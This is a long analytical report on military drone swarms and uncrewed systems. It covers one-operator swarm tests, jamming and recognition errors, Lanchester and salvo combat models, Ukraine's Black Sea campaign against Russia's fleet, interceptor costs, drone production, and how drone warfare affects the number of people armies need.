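Recent American tests have used fewer machines for harder tasks. In January 2026, one operator at a military range in Florida directed three drones that destroyed three separate targets with live warheads, according to Prus's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*. A month earlier, in Munich, Auterion had flown ten aircraft from three manufacturers with the same software, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* reports. Shared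 software matters because armed forces rarely buy all their drones from one company.

DARPA tested four ground vehicles at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in mid-October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes the exercise. An operator received satellite pictures and a tip about an enemy, then sent the vehicles to search the area. One scouted ahead while the other three waited, and then others moved up to cover it. After a simulated rocket strike on a target about 300 yards away, the last vehicle drove over a ridge to inspect the result. The vehicles moved and detected targets by themselves, but a person had to approve any attack.

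Four vehicles is far fewer than OFFSET used, but these drove off-road across rolling country. That is still very difficult in Ukraine, where Euromaidan Press reports that one company's ground robots drive themselves only across short stretches where there is no radio signal. DARPA's vehicles faced no real enemy, and the agency has planned more tests with serving soldiers for December.

This table compares the main claims:

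| System | Machines per operator | Setting | Who says so | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer (Ukraine) | Usually 3, up to 8 | Combat | The company and a Ukrainian officer | Partial: the officer is a user, but Pavlenko disputes that swarming is combat-proven |
| Swarmer (Ukraine) | 25 | Test | The company | None found |
| Pasika (Ukraine) | Small numbers, not specified | Combat | The company and a National Guard operator | Partial: the operator confirms its use, not the efficiency claims |
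| Lasar's Group bombers (Ukraine) | Up to 5 | Bombing raids | Ukrainian press | None found |
| V2U (Russia) | Not specified | Attack drone, no combat example given | The Economist | None found |
| Rostec loitering munitions (Russia) | 10 | Test | The company | None found |
| Artemida-10 (Russia) | 5 | Test | The company | None found |
| Israeli drones in Gaza, 2021 | Not specified | Combat | The Economist | None found for the degree of coordination |
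| Atlas (China) | Up to 96 | Televised demonstration | State television | None |
| Nemyx (United States) | 3 | Live-fire test | Auterion | Partial: a Pentagon video shows drones using Nemyx to hit several targets |
| DARPA ground vehicles (United States) | 4 | Test with simulated targets | DARPA | None found |

### Jamming and radio capacity

Drones in a swarm need to communicate with each other, and jamming can prevent this. Signals between neighbouring drones are harder to jam than those from a distant pilot, because they travel only a short way. Swarmer also limits the operator to one transmission a minute, but a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in that time, so a new order may arrive too late.

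Both sides keep changing their radio frequencies. In 2023, FPV drones in Ukraine mostly used two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they were using frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and Molloy reports that there were too few jammers at the front to cover the whole range. Drones can also receive orders through a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them, which jamming cannot affect. But the cable can break, and it connects the drone only to its operator. Drones in a cabled swarm would have to send messages to each other through equipment on the ground, and they might tangle or cut each other's cables.

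Larger groups also have more to communicate. If every drone sends a separate update to every other drone, three drones send six messages each time, 25 send 600, and 100 send 9,900. Broadcasting to every drone within range reduces this to one message per drone, but some drones then have to repeat messages for those out of range. Swarmer's drones overloaded their network by exchanging too much information.

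The Economist reports that some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, mainly because these networks are hard to expand. Video needs even more capacity. Tollast says that high-definition video links can suddenly get worse after a few kilometres, though newer equipment reaches ten kilometres or more.

### Recognition errors

Drones that share information can also share mistakes. Suppose software wrongly identifies a target 5 per cent of the time. If ten drones each identify their own target, and their errors are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one attacks the wrong thing, but almost no chance that all ten do. If all ten rely on a single scout, there is a 5 per cent chance that they all attack the wrong thing. The average number of mistaken attacks is the same in both cases, but relying on one scout makes it far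 more likely that all ten drones are wrong at once.

Swarms can reduce this risk if several drones look at the target from different angles before any attacks. That takes time and radio capacity, and it works poorly if a good decoy fools all the cameras in the same way. Kupriienko accepts that a swarm could make mistakes. He says a person can step in when a single drone goes wrong, but that this is impossible with a swarm, so the software has to handle failures itself.

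### Cost and countermeasures

Sine Engineering's chief executive, Andrii Chulyk, estimates that an FPV drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000. He puts a night-flying FPV drone with a pilot at about $700, including software that locks on to a target. The swarm drone therefore has to do the work of three or four ordinary ones to justify its price, not counting savings on pilots. His company argues that one automated drone can replace up to ten simpler ones on hard missions. That would easily justify the price, but the claim comes from a company that sells the technology. The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, prefers to add target-locking to cheap existing drones, and claims that this makes them two to four times more effective.

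Automation does not always save labour. Yevhen Lesin of Ukraine's Nemesis drone brigade told Ukrainian journalists that automatic launches from ground robots cause technical problems and require more people.

Enemy countermeasures can also make a swarm outdated soon after it enters service. One of the people Molloy interviewed said that FPV drones had changed their circuit boards, software and frequencies within a year. Updating a swarm may be harder than updating separate drones, because every member has to keep working with the others. If they all use the same software, one trick could defeat the whole group. Kupriienko's answer is to put the software on many types of drone, since an enemy who knows which type to look for can shoot it down more easily, according to Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025). But the version of Swarmer's system that the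 Journal described could not take evasive action under fire.

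## When do many cheap machines beat a few crewed ones?

Sine Engineering's chief executive expects a drone that can fight in a swarm to cost three or four times as much as an ordinary FPV drone. Whether it is worth the higher price depends on how much a force gains from numbers and good timing. Two simple models of combat help answer this. In the first, two forces shoot at each other until one has nothing left. In the second, a burst of missiles or drones attacks ships that can shoot some of them down.

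### Lanchester's square law

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out the first model during the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives its equations for a red force of R units and a green force of G units, where every unit can aim at any enemy unit. Each red unit destroys r green units per minute, and each green unit destroys g red ones:

dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

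Each force therefore shrinks at a rate that depends on how many enemies are still shooting at it. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the battle:

rR² − gG² = constant

A side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number. If red's strength is greater than green's, red wins, because only green can be reduced to zero units.

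Suppose 30 cheap machines fight 10 crewed ones, and each cheap machine has an effectiveness of 1:

| Effectiveness of each crewed machine | Strength of the 10 | Strength of the 30 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 900 | The 30 win with 28 left |
| 4 | 400 | 900 | The 30 win with 22 left |
| 9 | 900 | 900 | Draw |
| 12 | 1,200 | 900 | The 10 win with 5 left |

Crewed machines that are outnumbered three to one must each be nine times as effective to draw, because they face three times as many shooters and have to spread their own fire over three times as many targets.

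This advantage shrinks quickly if the 30 do not fight together. MacKay shows that splitting a force into equal groups that the enemy fights one at a time divides its strength by the number of groups. If the 30 arrive one group of ten at a time, their strength drops from 900 to 300, and the crewed machines need to be only three times as effective to draw.

Numbers also matter less when neither side can aim at individual targets. If both sides fire into an area where they know the enemy to be, as artillery often does, a force's strength rises in proportion to its numbers, not to their square. Something similar can happen in aimed combat if a few superior units always have a target while most of the enemies around them can't get into position to shoot.

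The model is a poor predictor of real battles. Researchers have tried to fit it to records of the Ardennes and Kursk, two large battles of the Second World War, and MacKay's impression is that it does not fit well. He thinks this is to be expected, since well-documented battles tend to be series of small engagements rather than one continuous fight.

It also assumes that a unit keeps firing until the enemy destroys it. An FPV drone or an explosive boat attacks only once. Davis (2025), a US Army colonel, argues in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that drones behave more like missiles, which guide themselves to the target, arrive in bursts and do a lot of damage with each hit. The defender can also shoot them down, which is rarely possible with bullets or shells. Davis therefore uses a different model for drones.

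### The salvo model

Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, describes that model, which he developed at the US Naval Postgraduate School. A salvo is a group of missiles that arrive together. The number of ships it disables is:

ships disabled = (well-aimed missiles − missiles the defenders stop) / hits needed to disable one ship

The result can't be less than zero or more than the number of ships present. Hughes assumes the defenders stop every missile up to a limit and none beyond it.

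Suppose explosive boats attack a ship that can stop 16 of them, and two hits disable it:

| Boats arriving together | Stopped | Hits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | No damage |
| 16 | 16 | 0 | No damage |
| 17 | 16 | 1 | The ship loses half its fighting power |
| 18 | 16 | 2 | The ship is out of action |
| 36 | 16 | 20 | The same, with 18 boats wasted |

In Lanchester's model every extra unit helps a little, but here the first 16 boats achieve nothing and the next two disable a warship. Hughes estimates that sinking a ship takes two to four times as many hits as disabling it.

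An attacker with too few boats should therefore concentrate them. Armstrong (2006), in *Effective Attacks In The Salvo Combat Model*, works out how many targets to attack with a given salvo. If two of these ships defend themselves separately, 20 boats will disable one if they all attack it, but will do no damage if they split evenly between the two. Under his rule, splitting evenly becomes as good as concentrating at 34 boats, when 17 attack each ship and each ship loses half its fighting power. With 36, the attacker can disable both.

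In the model, greater numbers are also an advantage in a battle between fleets. In *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, Hughes (1995) gives an example in which a fleet with twice as many ships can match an enemy whose ships each have twice the striking power, defences and ability to absorb hits. This is an argument for spreading a navy's money over more ships, and in his earlier report Hughes suggested combining strong ships with many expendable ones.

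Attacking first can matter more than numbers or quality. Hughes illustrates this with the aircraft carriers of 1942, when one carrier's aircraft could put roughly one enemy carrier out of action. If three carriers faced two and attacked first, they would disable both and lose none. If the two attacked first, they would have only one carrier left to fight. Cheap machines can help a side attack first by scouting, even if they carry no weapons.

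### Arriving together

The number of boats a ship can stop depends on how far apart they arrive. Suppose the ship's guns can reach a boat when it is 160 seconds away and need ten seconds to destroy each one, and that two boats must get through to disable the ship. If all the boats come into range at the same moment, the ship has time to stop 16, so the attacker needs 18. If they come five seconds apart, the ship stops the first 31, so the attacker needs 33. If they come ten seconds apart, the ship destroys each boat before the next comes into range, so no number is enough unless the ship runs out of ammunition.

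One-to-many control is supposed to provide this timing. Eighteen pilots can agree on a moment to attack, but each then has to allow for waves, detours and the speed of the other boats. Software that tracks every boat can slow down the leaders so that the whole group arrives together. It has to do so without waiting for the operator, because Cummings and Mitchell's operators could overlook a problem for minutes, and here a delay of five seconds nearly doubles the number of boats needed.

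Jamming could keep the boats from arriving together. If it splits 18 boats into three groups of six that arrive minutes apart, the ship can stop all of them. An attacker who can't keep a group together may do better to send boats one by one for days, hoping to use up the ship's ammunition and tire out its crew.

Machines also fail on the way. Suppose each boat has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the ship in working order. If the attacker sends 18, the chance that all arrive is only 2 per cent. Sending 23 raises the chance that at least 18 arrive to 69 per cent, and sending 26 raises it to 94 per cent. These figures assume that the boats fail independently, which they would not if the enemy jammed them all. Armstrong likewise finds that a salvo of just the right size is far from certain to succeed once chance is taken into account. He advises adding the largest safety margin against ships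 that rely on shooting missiles down, as most modern warships do.

### Ukraine's campaign in the Black Sea

Russia's Black Sea Fleet had roughly 80 warships and boats in February 2022, according to BlackSeaNews' *Database of Ukrainian Attacks on Russian Ships*, which a Ukrainian monitoring group compiles. The naval analyst Sutton records that by early March most of Ukraine's warships had been sunk, scuttled or captured, and Russia had blockaded the north-western Black Sea.

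Missiles did the first serious damage to the Russian fleet. Within a ten-day period early in the war, missiles fired from land sank the cruiser Moskva and damaged the frigate Admiral Essen, according to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *One Tool Among Many*. In June 2022 missiles hit a tug taking soldiers and weapons to Russian-occupied Snake Island, despite the air defence system on board. Russia left the island once it became clear that Ukraine would destroy any supply ship that approached, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *A sinking fleet*.

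The first large attack by uncrewed boats came on 29 October 2022, when seven of them and nine aerial drones attacked the naval base at Sevastopol. They reportedly damaged the frigate Admiral Makarov and a minesweeper but destroyed neither (Defense One (2024)). Russia responded with increasingly elaborate harbour defences, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *Black Sea Drone War* reports that these limited the damage from several later boat attacks. In the salvo model, these defences raised the number of boats Russia could stop.

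Ukraine then built boats that could catch ships at sea, away from the harbour defences. In summer 2023 one of them nearly sank the landing ship Olenegorsky Gornyak outside the Russian port of Novorossiysk. USVs have since sunk or destroyed another landing ship, a missile corvette, a patrol ship, a minesweeper and several smaller craft, according to RUSI's *Uncrewed Platforms Have Been Critical to Ukraine’s Success in the Black Sea*.

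According to the commentary, even failed attacks had an effect. Russia moved almost all its major ships to Novorossiysk, cut back its patrols and rerouted its supply line to Syria to avoid the Black Sea. British intelligence also attributed the fleet's move east to Ukrainian strikes, as reported in Ukrinform's *British intelligence explains implications of Ukraine’s strikes on Russian Navy assets*.

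### How much did Russia lose?

The published totals measure different things. SlashGear's *Ukraine Keeps Sinking Russian Ships In The Black Sea* reports that Oryx, a group that counts losses it can confirm from photographs and video, lists at least 21 destroyed vessels, including nine warships. The Georgetown Security Studies Review estimates that the fleet lost about 40 per cent of its effective capability in three years. BlackSeaNews counts at least 62 successful attacks on Russian warships up to April 2026, including attacks by missiles as well as drones and boats.

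The 62 successful attacks may include several on the same ship. Ukraine says it has hit the frigate Admiral Makarov at least four times, in October 2022 and in March, April and August 2026. If these claims are right, the attacks damaged the frigate without sinking it. Russia can repair a damaged ship that stays afloat, and Ukraine then has to attack it again.

Novorossiysk has not been a safe refuge either. In March 2026, drones damaged at least five ships there, according to a Telegram channel quoted in The Insider's *At least five Russian warships damaged by Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026). In April, Russia claimed to have shot down nearly 150 drones in three hours, while Ukraine claimed one hit on a frigate, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Strikes Frigate and Oil Terminal in Massive Attack on Novorossiysk* (2026).

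If Russia's figure is correct, its defences destroyed one drone every 72 seconds on average. An attack spread out like that gives gun and missile crews time to deal with each drone, which might help explain why so many drones made so few hits on ships. But the drones probably came in groups, and at least 50 were reportedly heading for the oil terminal, so the average is a poor guide to what any one ship faced.

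On 12 August Ukraine attacked the same port with jet-powered drones, anti-ship missiles and USVs. Its military says it hit two frigates, a missile ship and a patrol vessel. Satellite pictures suggested that the damage was not catastrophic, and none of the four was visibly burning or sinking (The Maritime Executive, *Ukraine Confirms Hits on Four Russian Warships at Novorossiysk*, 2026). Kyiv claimed hits on several more warships in September, including one that carries cruise missiles (RFE/RL, *Ukraine Strikes Russian Warships And Oil Terminal In Novorossiisk*, 2026).

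The campaign broadly fits the salvo model, since defences that could handle small attacks did worse against larger or more varied ones. It does not test the threshold, because neither side's claims are detailed enough to show how many boats or drones reached a particular ship at the same moment and how many its crew stopped. The campaign is also weak evidence for one-to-many control, because a separate crew for each boat could have carried out the same attacks.

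### What Ukraine gained, and what it did not

Ukraine achieved sea denial, meaning it stopped Russia from using an area of sea freely. It has not gained control of that area or disarmed the Russian fleet. Each of the two frigates hit in August has eight launch cells for cruise missiles of types that Russia routinely fires at Ukraine.

Uncrewed boats also had help from mines and anti-ship missiles. The Center for Maritime Strategy credits the result to the combination and considers the missiles more lethal than the boats. Missiles drove the larger Russian ships away from the coast, which made it easier for Ukraine to operate boats there.

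Geography also helped. The only way into the Black Sea from the Mediterranean is through the Turkish straits, which closed to warships on 28 February 2022. Russia therefore could not replace its losses with ships it had in the Mediterranean. A navy fighting in the open Pacific could send replacements and usually keep its ships much further from the enemy's coast.

Russia has adapted, though slowly. In December 2025 it ordered ports to inspect the hulls of foreign ships for explosives, but within weeks a Ukrainian underwater drone hit a submarine at its mooring. Russia is also building its own USVs. The Strategist's *Copying Ukraine, Russia has begun using uncrewed boats at sea* reports that in January 2026 the British Ministry of Defence judged that Russia was trying to catch up with Ukraine in both using these boats and stopping them.

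Defenders can also use many cheap machines. CEPA's *Sea Drone Swarms* suggests surrounding crewed warships with friendly drones, and notes that navies originally built destroyers to protect battleships from swarms of torpedo boats. If ten defending drones each stop one boat, the ship in the earlier example can stop 26 instead of 16, and the attacker needs 28 boats.

The defending drones need enough range to do this. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulated one swarm attacking another and found a sharp threshold. When the defenders' weapons range fell below a critical value, the attacking swarm became as effective as one 10 to 100 times its size. The paper limits this result to the scenario it modelled, but it is a reason to be careful with simple counts of drones on each side.

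### The price of stopping a drone

If each side can cancel one of the other's machines by buying one more of its own, the side with the cheaper machine has the advantage. Analysts call this comparison of prices the cost exchange.

Davis gives an extreme example. The US Navy's SM-3 interceptor costs more than $15 million, while the drones that the Houthi movement in Yemen launched at ships in the Red Sea cost between $2,000 and $20,000. The interceptor therefore costs more than 750 times as much as even the most expensive of these drones. This ratio exaggerates the problem, because the SM-3 is designed to destroy ballistic missiles and a warship has cheaper ways to shoot down a drone, including its guns.

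The American position was still expensive to sustain. According to Davis, the United States spent $5 billion in a year on operations against the Houthis without measurably reducing the extra costs their attacks imposed on world shipping. Meanwhile, the Houthis collected an estimated $180 million a month in "protection fees" from shipping companies.

Cheap interceptor drones change the sum. Suppose the attacker's drone costs $20,000, and the defender can choose between two weapons with invented prices:

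| Defence | Price of each shot | Shots per drone destroyed | Cost per drone destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided missile | $1,000,000 | 1.5 | $1,500,000 |
| Interceptor drone | $3,000 | 3 | $9,000 |

An attack by 100 drones costs the attacker $2 million. Stopping it costs $150 million with missiles but only $900,000 with interceptor drones, although the interceptors miss more often. Against FPV drones that cost $700 each, an interceptor would cost almost 13 times as much as its target. Interceptor drones are therefore most useful against larger, long-range drones, and a defender needs something cheaper for the small ones, such as guns, nets or jamming.

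Ukraine uses several kinds of interceptor drone. Some ram the enemy drone, some attack from above, where drones usually have no camera, and others carry small guns. If every interceptor needs its own pilot, a defender facing 100 drones at once needs many pilots. Defenders therefore have as much reason as attackers to want one person to control many drones.

A defender also has to consider what the drone would have hit. Paying $1.5 million to save a $40 million ship makes sense even if the drone was cheap. The greater danger is running out of missiles. Davis quotes a claim that the US Navy once fired a year's production of SM-3s in an hour during the Red Sea operations. A ship that has used its last missile can stop far fewer attackers, and it may have to sail a long way to reload.

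Laser shots could in theory be very cheap, but Davis notes that developers have promised laser weapons for decades with little result. The weapons need so much power that for now they mostly suit fixed sites and large ships.

### Precise mass on land

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, uses the term "precise mass" for accurate weapons cheap enough to use in large numbers. Armies once had to choose between a few accurate weapons and many inaccurate ones. Davis attributes the change mainly to cheaper electronics, and calculates that a satellite navigation receiver now costs 0.13 per cent of what it did in 1980.

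For the price of one Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, an army can build more than 130 FPV drones, according to Davis. If only one drone in ten succeeds, they still destroy 13 targets, and the success rate may be higher than that. *Game of drones*, from the Polish research institute OSW, estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of FPV strikes in Ukraine fail to destroy their targets, mostly because of armour and jamming. If the other 20 to 40 per cent succeed, 130 drones would destroy between 26 and 52 targets. The comparison with the Javelin is rough, because many of these targets would be easier to destroy than a tank.

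Davis also calculates that one operator, flying one drone at a time, could attack an approaching tank six times before it came close enough to fire back. A tank whose defences can stop two drones at once could survive all six attacks, but if the operator could send all six drones together, four would get through. This is the salvo threshold on a much smaller scale, and it explains why an army might pay extra for coordination even when it has plenty of pilots.

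An army still has to gather its forces to capture ground, but cheap drones make this dangerous. Davis thinks Lanchester's law applies only in the short period when an attacker has suppressed the enemy's drones and sensors around an objective. Before and after that, the troops have to spread out, because a large group attracts more drones. An army that relies on crewed vehicles can therefore outnumber its enemy overall but rarely be able to use its larger force in one place.

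This does not make crewed vehicles or artillery obsolete. Few drones can lift a 155-millimetre artillery shell, let alone deliver many in a minute. Drones can find targets for the artillery, correct its aim, and stop a column of vehicles so that the guns can destroy it. Davis compares tanks to heavy cavalry and says drones are taking over some of the light cavalry's work, such as scouting.

### Getting the machines to the fight

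Davis reports that small drones now regularly fly more than 30 kilometres, which is enough for a front line in Ukraine. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so a force using the same drones there would have to carry them most of the way by ship, aircraft or larger drone.

Whatever carries short-range drones to the fight becomes the target. An enemy who disables a ship with 200 drones aboard may stop all those it has not yet launched. Spreading the drones over ten vessels reduces that risk, but each vessel needs fuel, maintenance and protection. Longer-range drones avoid the problem but cost more, so a force can buy fewer of them.

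Weather also affects small machines more than large ones. Rain and fog make it harder for cameras to find targets, strong wind can drain a drone's battery, and rough seas slow small boats. If bad weather keeps half the group from taking off, the rest may be too few to get past the defences. The attacker may have to wait, which gives a crewed ship time to leave.

A force can also have too many attackers and too little support. MacKay adds support units to Lanchester's model and assumes that fighting units become more effective in proportion to the support each receives. A force is then strongest with half its units in support. A force of 100 units with 50 fighting and 50 in support has a strength of 50 × 50, or 2,500. If it cuts support to 20 so that 80 can fight, its strength falls to 80 × 20, or 1,600. The exact split depends on MacKay's assumption, but the calculation shows how a force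 can become weaker by adding drones if doing so leaves fewer people to carry, repair and launch them.

### Building enough of them

In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of uncrewed machines within two years to counter China's larger numbers. Clark told Congress there was little evidence that American industry could do this. The Pentagon had bought so few uncrewed machines that manufacturers had little reason to expand, and some companies that had invested in factories had lost money or left the business.

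Ukraine builds drones on a much larger scale. It produced about 2.2 million in 2024, and OSW expected more than 4.5 million in 2025, over 2 million of them FPV drones. According to Davis, a single Ukrainian company makes more than 30,000 a month, enough to make 5,000 in about five days. Most of these are small drones for use near the front, so they would be of limited help in the Pacific, the region the Pentagon intended Replicator for.

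Even production on this scale does not meet demand. OSW estimates that a Ukrainian brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month and needs about 2,500. Armed forces lose so many cheap machines that the rate of production matters more than the stockpile at the start of a war.

China has a large advantage here. In 2024, Ukraine imported nearly 600,000 Chinese drones weighing up to 7 kilograms, which made up 98 per cent of its imports in that class. China's share was about 32 per cent for drones of 7 to 25 kilograms and under 10 per cent for heavier ones. Ukrainian factories also rely on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics, and about 90 per cent of the optical fibre available for cable-guided drones comes from China.

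OSW thinks China is unlikely to cut off these supplies completely, partly because many of them reach Ukraine through other countries, such as Poland. The United States could not expect the same in a war with China. It would have to build the parts at home or buy them from allies, probably at a higher price.

Clark doubts that the United States could win a contest of numbers even if Replicator succeeded. China would fight close to home and could concentrate on American forces, while the United States has commitments around the world. He argues that China can produce targets more cheaply and in larger numbers than the United States can produce successful shots at them. He wants the Pentagon to combine uncrewed machines with its existing ships and aircraft in many ways, so that Chinese commanders find it harder to predict what they will face.

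## Do armed forces then need fewer people?

Whether cheap machines save people depends on how many people come with each one. The number has two parts:

people per machine = operators per machine / control ratio + support staff per machine

The first part shrinks as each operator takes on more machines, but the second does not. For example, a drone team might have one pilot and five other people. With one drone per pilot, it needs 1/1 + 5 = 6 people per drone. If the pilot directs ten drones, the figure is 1/10 + 5 = 5.1. Raising the control ratio tenfold cuts the staff needed per drone by 15 per cent, and no control ratio can bring the figure below five.

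The saving changes a great deal with the assumptions about support work, as these invented cases show:

| Case | People per drone, ratio of 1 | People per drone, ratio of 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot, five support staff | 6 | 5.1 | 15% fewer |
| One pilot, one helper | 2 | 1.1 | 45% fewer |
| One pilot, five support staff, and automation halves the support work | 6 | 2.6 | 57% fewer |
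| One pilot, five support staff, and the support work grows by a fifth | 6 | 6.1 | 2% more |

The last case could happen if drones fly more often because they no longer have to wait for a pilot, and so need more batteries and repairs. A Reaper patrol resembles the first case, since pilots and sensor operators make up less than 15 per cent of its staff. Two soldiers with a box of FPV drones are closer to the second case.

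A commander also has to decide what to do with people no longer needed to operate the existing drones. Once a force with 600 people and 100 drones needs only 5.1 people per drone, it can release 90 people, or keep all 600 and fly 117 drones. The second choice is more tempting in wartime, and both armies in Ukraine have gone further by moving more people into drone units.

### Ukraine's drone branch

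In 2024 Ukraine created the Unmanned Systems Forces, which Molloy describes as the world's first separate military branch for uncrewed machines. In June 2026 the branch had 2.5 per cent of the country's military personnel and claimed responsibility for about a third of Russian losses over the previous 12 months, according to *Ukraine's drone commander wants to cut Crimea off from Russia*, a Reuters report reprinted in The Straits Times. Its commander, Robert Brovdi, said it had killed more than 50,900 Russian servicemen in the first five months of the year, at an average cost of about $918 each. Reuters could not verify the figures.

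If the claim is right, each member of the branch accounts for about 19 times as many Russian losses as the average member of the other forces. But those other forces include cooks, mechanics, air defence crews and the infantry who keep the Russians from reaching the drone pilots. They also include many drone crews. Every line battalion has its own drone company and every brigade a drone battalion, according to Oleksandr Syrskyi, then the commander-in-chief, in Censor.NET's *About 60% of damage on front line is caused by drones*. He credited drones with about 60 per cent of firepower at the front, and the Unmanned Systems Forces with 33 per cent of the damage. If the two percentages measure the same thing, almost half of the damage done by drones comes from crews not counted in the 2.5 per cent.

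The branch is growing. In October 2025 it opened 15,000 new posts, half of them for specialists from civilian life, according to Euromaidan Press' *Every second Russian will fall to drones* (2025). ArmyInform's *From regiments to brigades* (2025) describes how it was turning regiments into brigades, and in September 2026 it was forming its second new brigade in two months (Euromaidan Press' *Second drone brigade in two months*). Brovdi wants it to make up 5 per cent of the armed forces. Doubling its manpower is unlikely to double its effect. The branch claimed 35 per cent of verified Russian losses when it had 2 per cent of the manpower, and claims about a third now that it has 2.5 per cent, but these figures are too rough to prove much.

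Russia set up its own drone branch in November 2025. Syrskyi put it at 101,000 people in April 2026, with a target of 165,500 by the end of the year (Terajima (2026), in *Russia plans to increase its Unmanned Systems Forces to 165,500*). Brovdi gave similar figures of 86,000 at the start of the year and 114,000 by May, with a target of 168,000 (Kyiv Independent (2026), in *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says*). Both sets of figures come from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, but Russia's training plans also suggest growth. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) reports that Russia means to train a million drone specialists by 2030 and to teach the subject in three quarters of its schools.

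The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* quotes a Russian military blogger's claim that only 100 of the 300 troops in an assault battalion may be able to take part in assaults. Others are working as drone operators, signallers and evacuation specialists, often informally. Drones have created new jobs in such a battalion, but its commanders still want men for frontal attacks.

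### An army short of infantry

Ukraine is fighting with fewer soldiers than it wants. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that front-line units often have 50 to 60 per cent of the people they should, and some have only 30 per cent. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that about 200,000 troops were absent without leave in January 2026 and around 2 million men were avoiding mobilisation. Analysts estimated the overall shortfall at 300,000.

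In some sectors no more than 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front, or one for every 400 to 800 metres. NATO's Cold War planners assumed far more fighters would be needed. Drones watch the gaps, artillery fires at what they find, and mines slow anyone who gets through. *No tenemos infantería*, UNDEF's reprint of Livingstone's article, quotes one commander who described areas with "absolutely no Ukrainian infantry". It also suggests that 12 drone operators with enough aircraft can do the work of dozens of infantry.

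That is good evidence that machines let a force defend a given length of front with fewer people in the trenches, but weaker evidence that the whole army needs fewer people. If 12 soldiers are now where there used to be 60, the reason may be a better way to defend or a shortage that the defenders are barely surviving. In Ukraine it is probably some of each. The count should also include the operators behind the line and the people who supply them.

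### Ground robots on the supply run

The clearest case of machines taking over soldiers' work is the last few kilometres of the supply line. FPV drones have made this stretch too dangerous for trucks, so wheeled and tracked robots now carry food and ammunition forward and bring wounded soldiers back. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) gives monthly totals from the Defence Ministry, and Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) adds October:

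| Month of 2026 | Supply and evacuation missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| March | 9,072 |
| May | 14,059 |
| July | 19,940 |
| August | 25,143 |
| October | 31,398 |

Units earn points for each mission they log and can spend them on equipment, which gives them a reason to log every trip. Even so, other reports suggest the change is real. Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026) cites a November 2025 BBC report that robots brought up to 90 per cent of supplies to front-line positions around Pokrovsk. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* reports that they handle 70 per cent of front-line logistics in one brigade.

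This may not save much labour. The Lowy Institute describes a unit that sent one robot on 18 trips in a month, totalling 88.5 hours on the move, or nearly five hours a trip. Somebody usually has to steer the robot or at least watch it. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) concludes that because people operate these robots remotely, they "do not drastically reduce overall personnel requirements". The operator does the driver's work from a safer place, so staffing still requires about one operator per robot.

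The robots themselves are fairly expensive. CEPA's *Ukraine’s drone war comes down to earth* reports that one manufacturer's model costs about $30,000, or around $50,000 with a heavy machine gun. UNIAN's *Україна нарощує армію НРК, але зима стане серйозним випробуванням* (2026) reports that Ukraine had already signed contracts for more than 20,000 ground robots in 2026, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025. Mud, snow and the effect of cold on batteries will be a challenge for the robots over the winter.

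If the robots fail, people have to take over their work. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, and that the losses are forcing Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply again (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The Ukrainian General Staff's count is lower, at 3,213 since 2022, so the size of the loss is uncertain. But an army that has reassigned its drivers and porters could be in serious trouble if an enemy learns to destroy robots faster than factories replace them.

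### Holding and taking ground

In late 2025 a Ukrainian robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position by itself for 45 days. According to the Atlantic Council, it needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours, so somebody serviced it about 22 times. Soldiers still benefited greatly, because none of them had to live in the position.

Robots have had mixed results in attacks. In an assault described by the Wall Street Journal, a Ukrainian brigade took a Russian position with about 50 aerial drones and an unspecified number of ground robots, then sent soldiers in to secure it (404 Media, *Ukraine says Russians are surrendering to robots*). In autumn 2026 Ukraine sent 28 armed robots forward without infantry, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Axe thinks the defeat matters little because Ukraine is building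 tens of thousands of robots and the next 28 might succeed. That may be right, but at $50,000 each, 28 robots would cost $1.4 million, and even a successful attack would not settle who occupies the ground.

According to RAND, infantry are hard to replace with robots because soldiers can climb, jump and wade through places that stop wheels and tracks. Most robots also depend on a radio link or a cable to their operator. A robot that drove itself would not need that connection, but the computing power required to drive across a battlefield would make it much more expensive.

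Small groups of Russian soldiers also slip between thinly held Ukrainian positions and into towns, and the Atlantic Council says it takes soldiers to clear them out. CEPA quotes a Ukrainian as saying, "Where there is no Ukrainian infantry, the enemies will be". Michael Kofman, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, told Reuters that drones could in time cut Crimea off, but that driving Russian forces back would still require a coordinated ground offensive.

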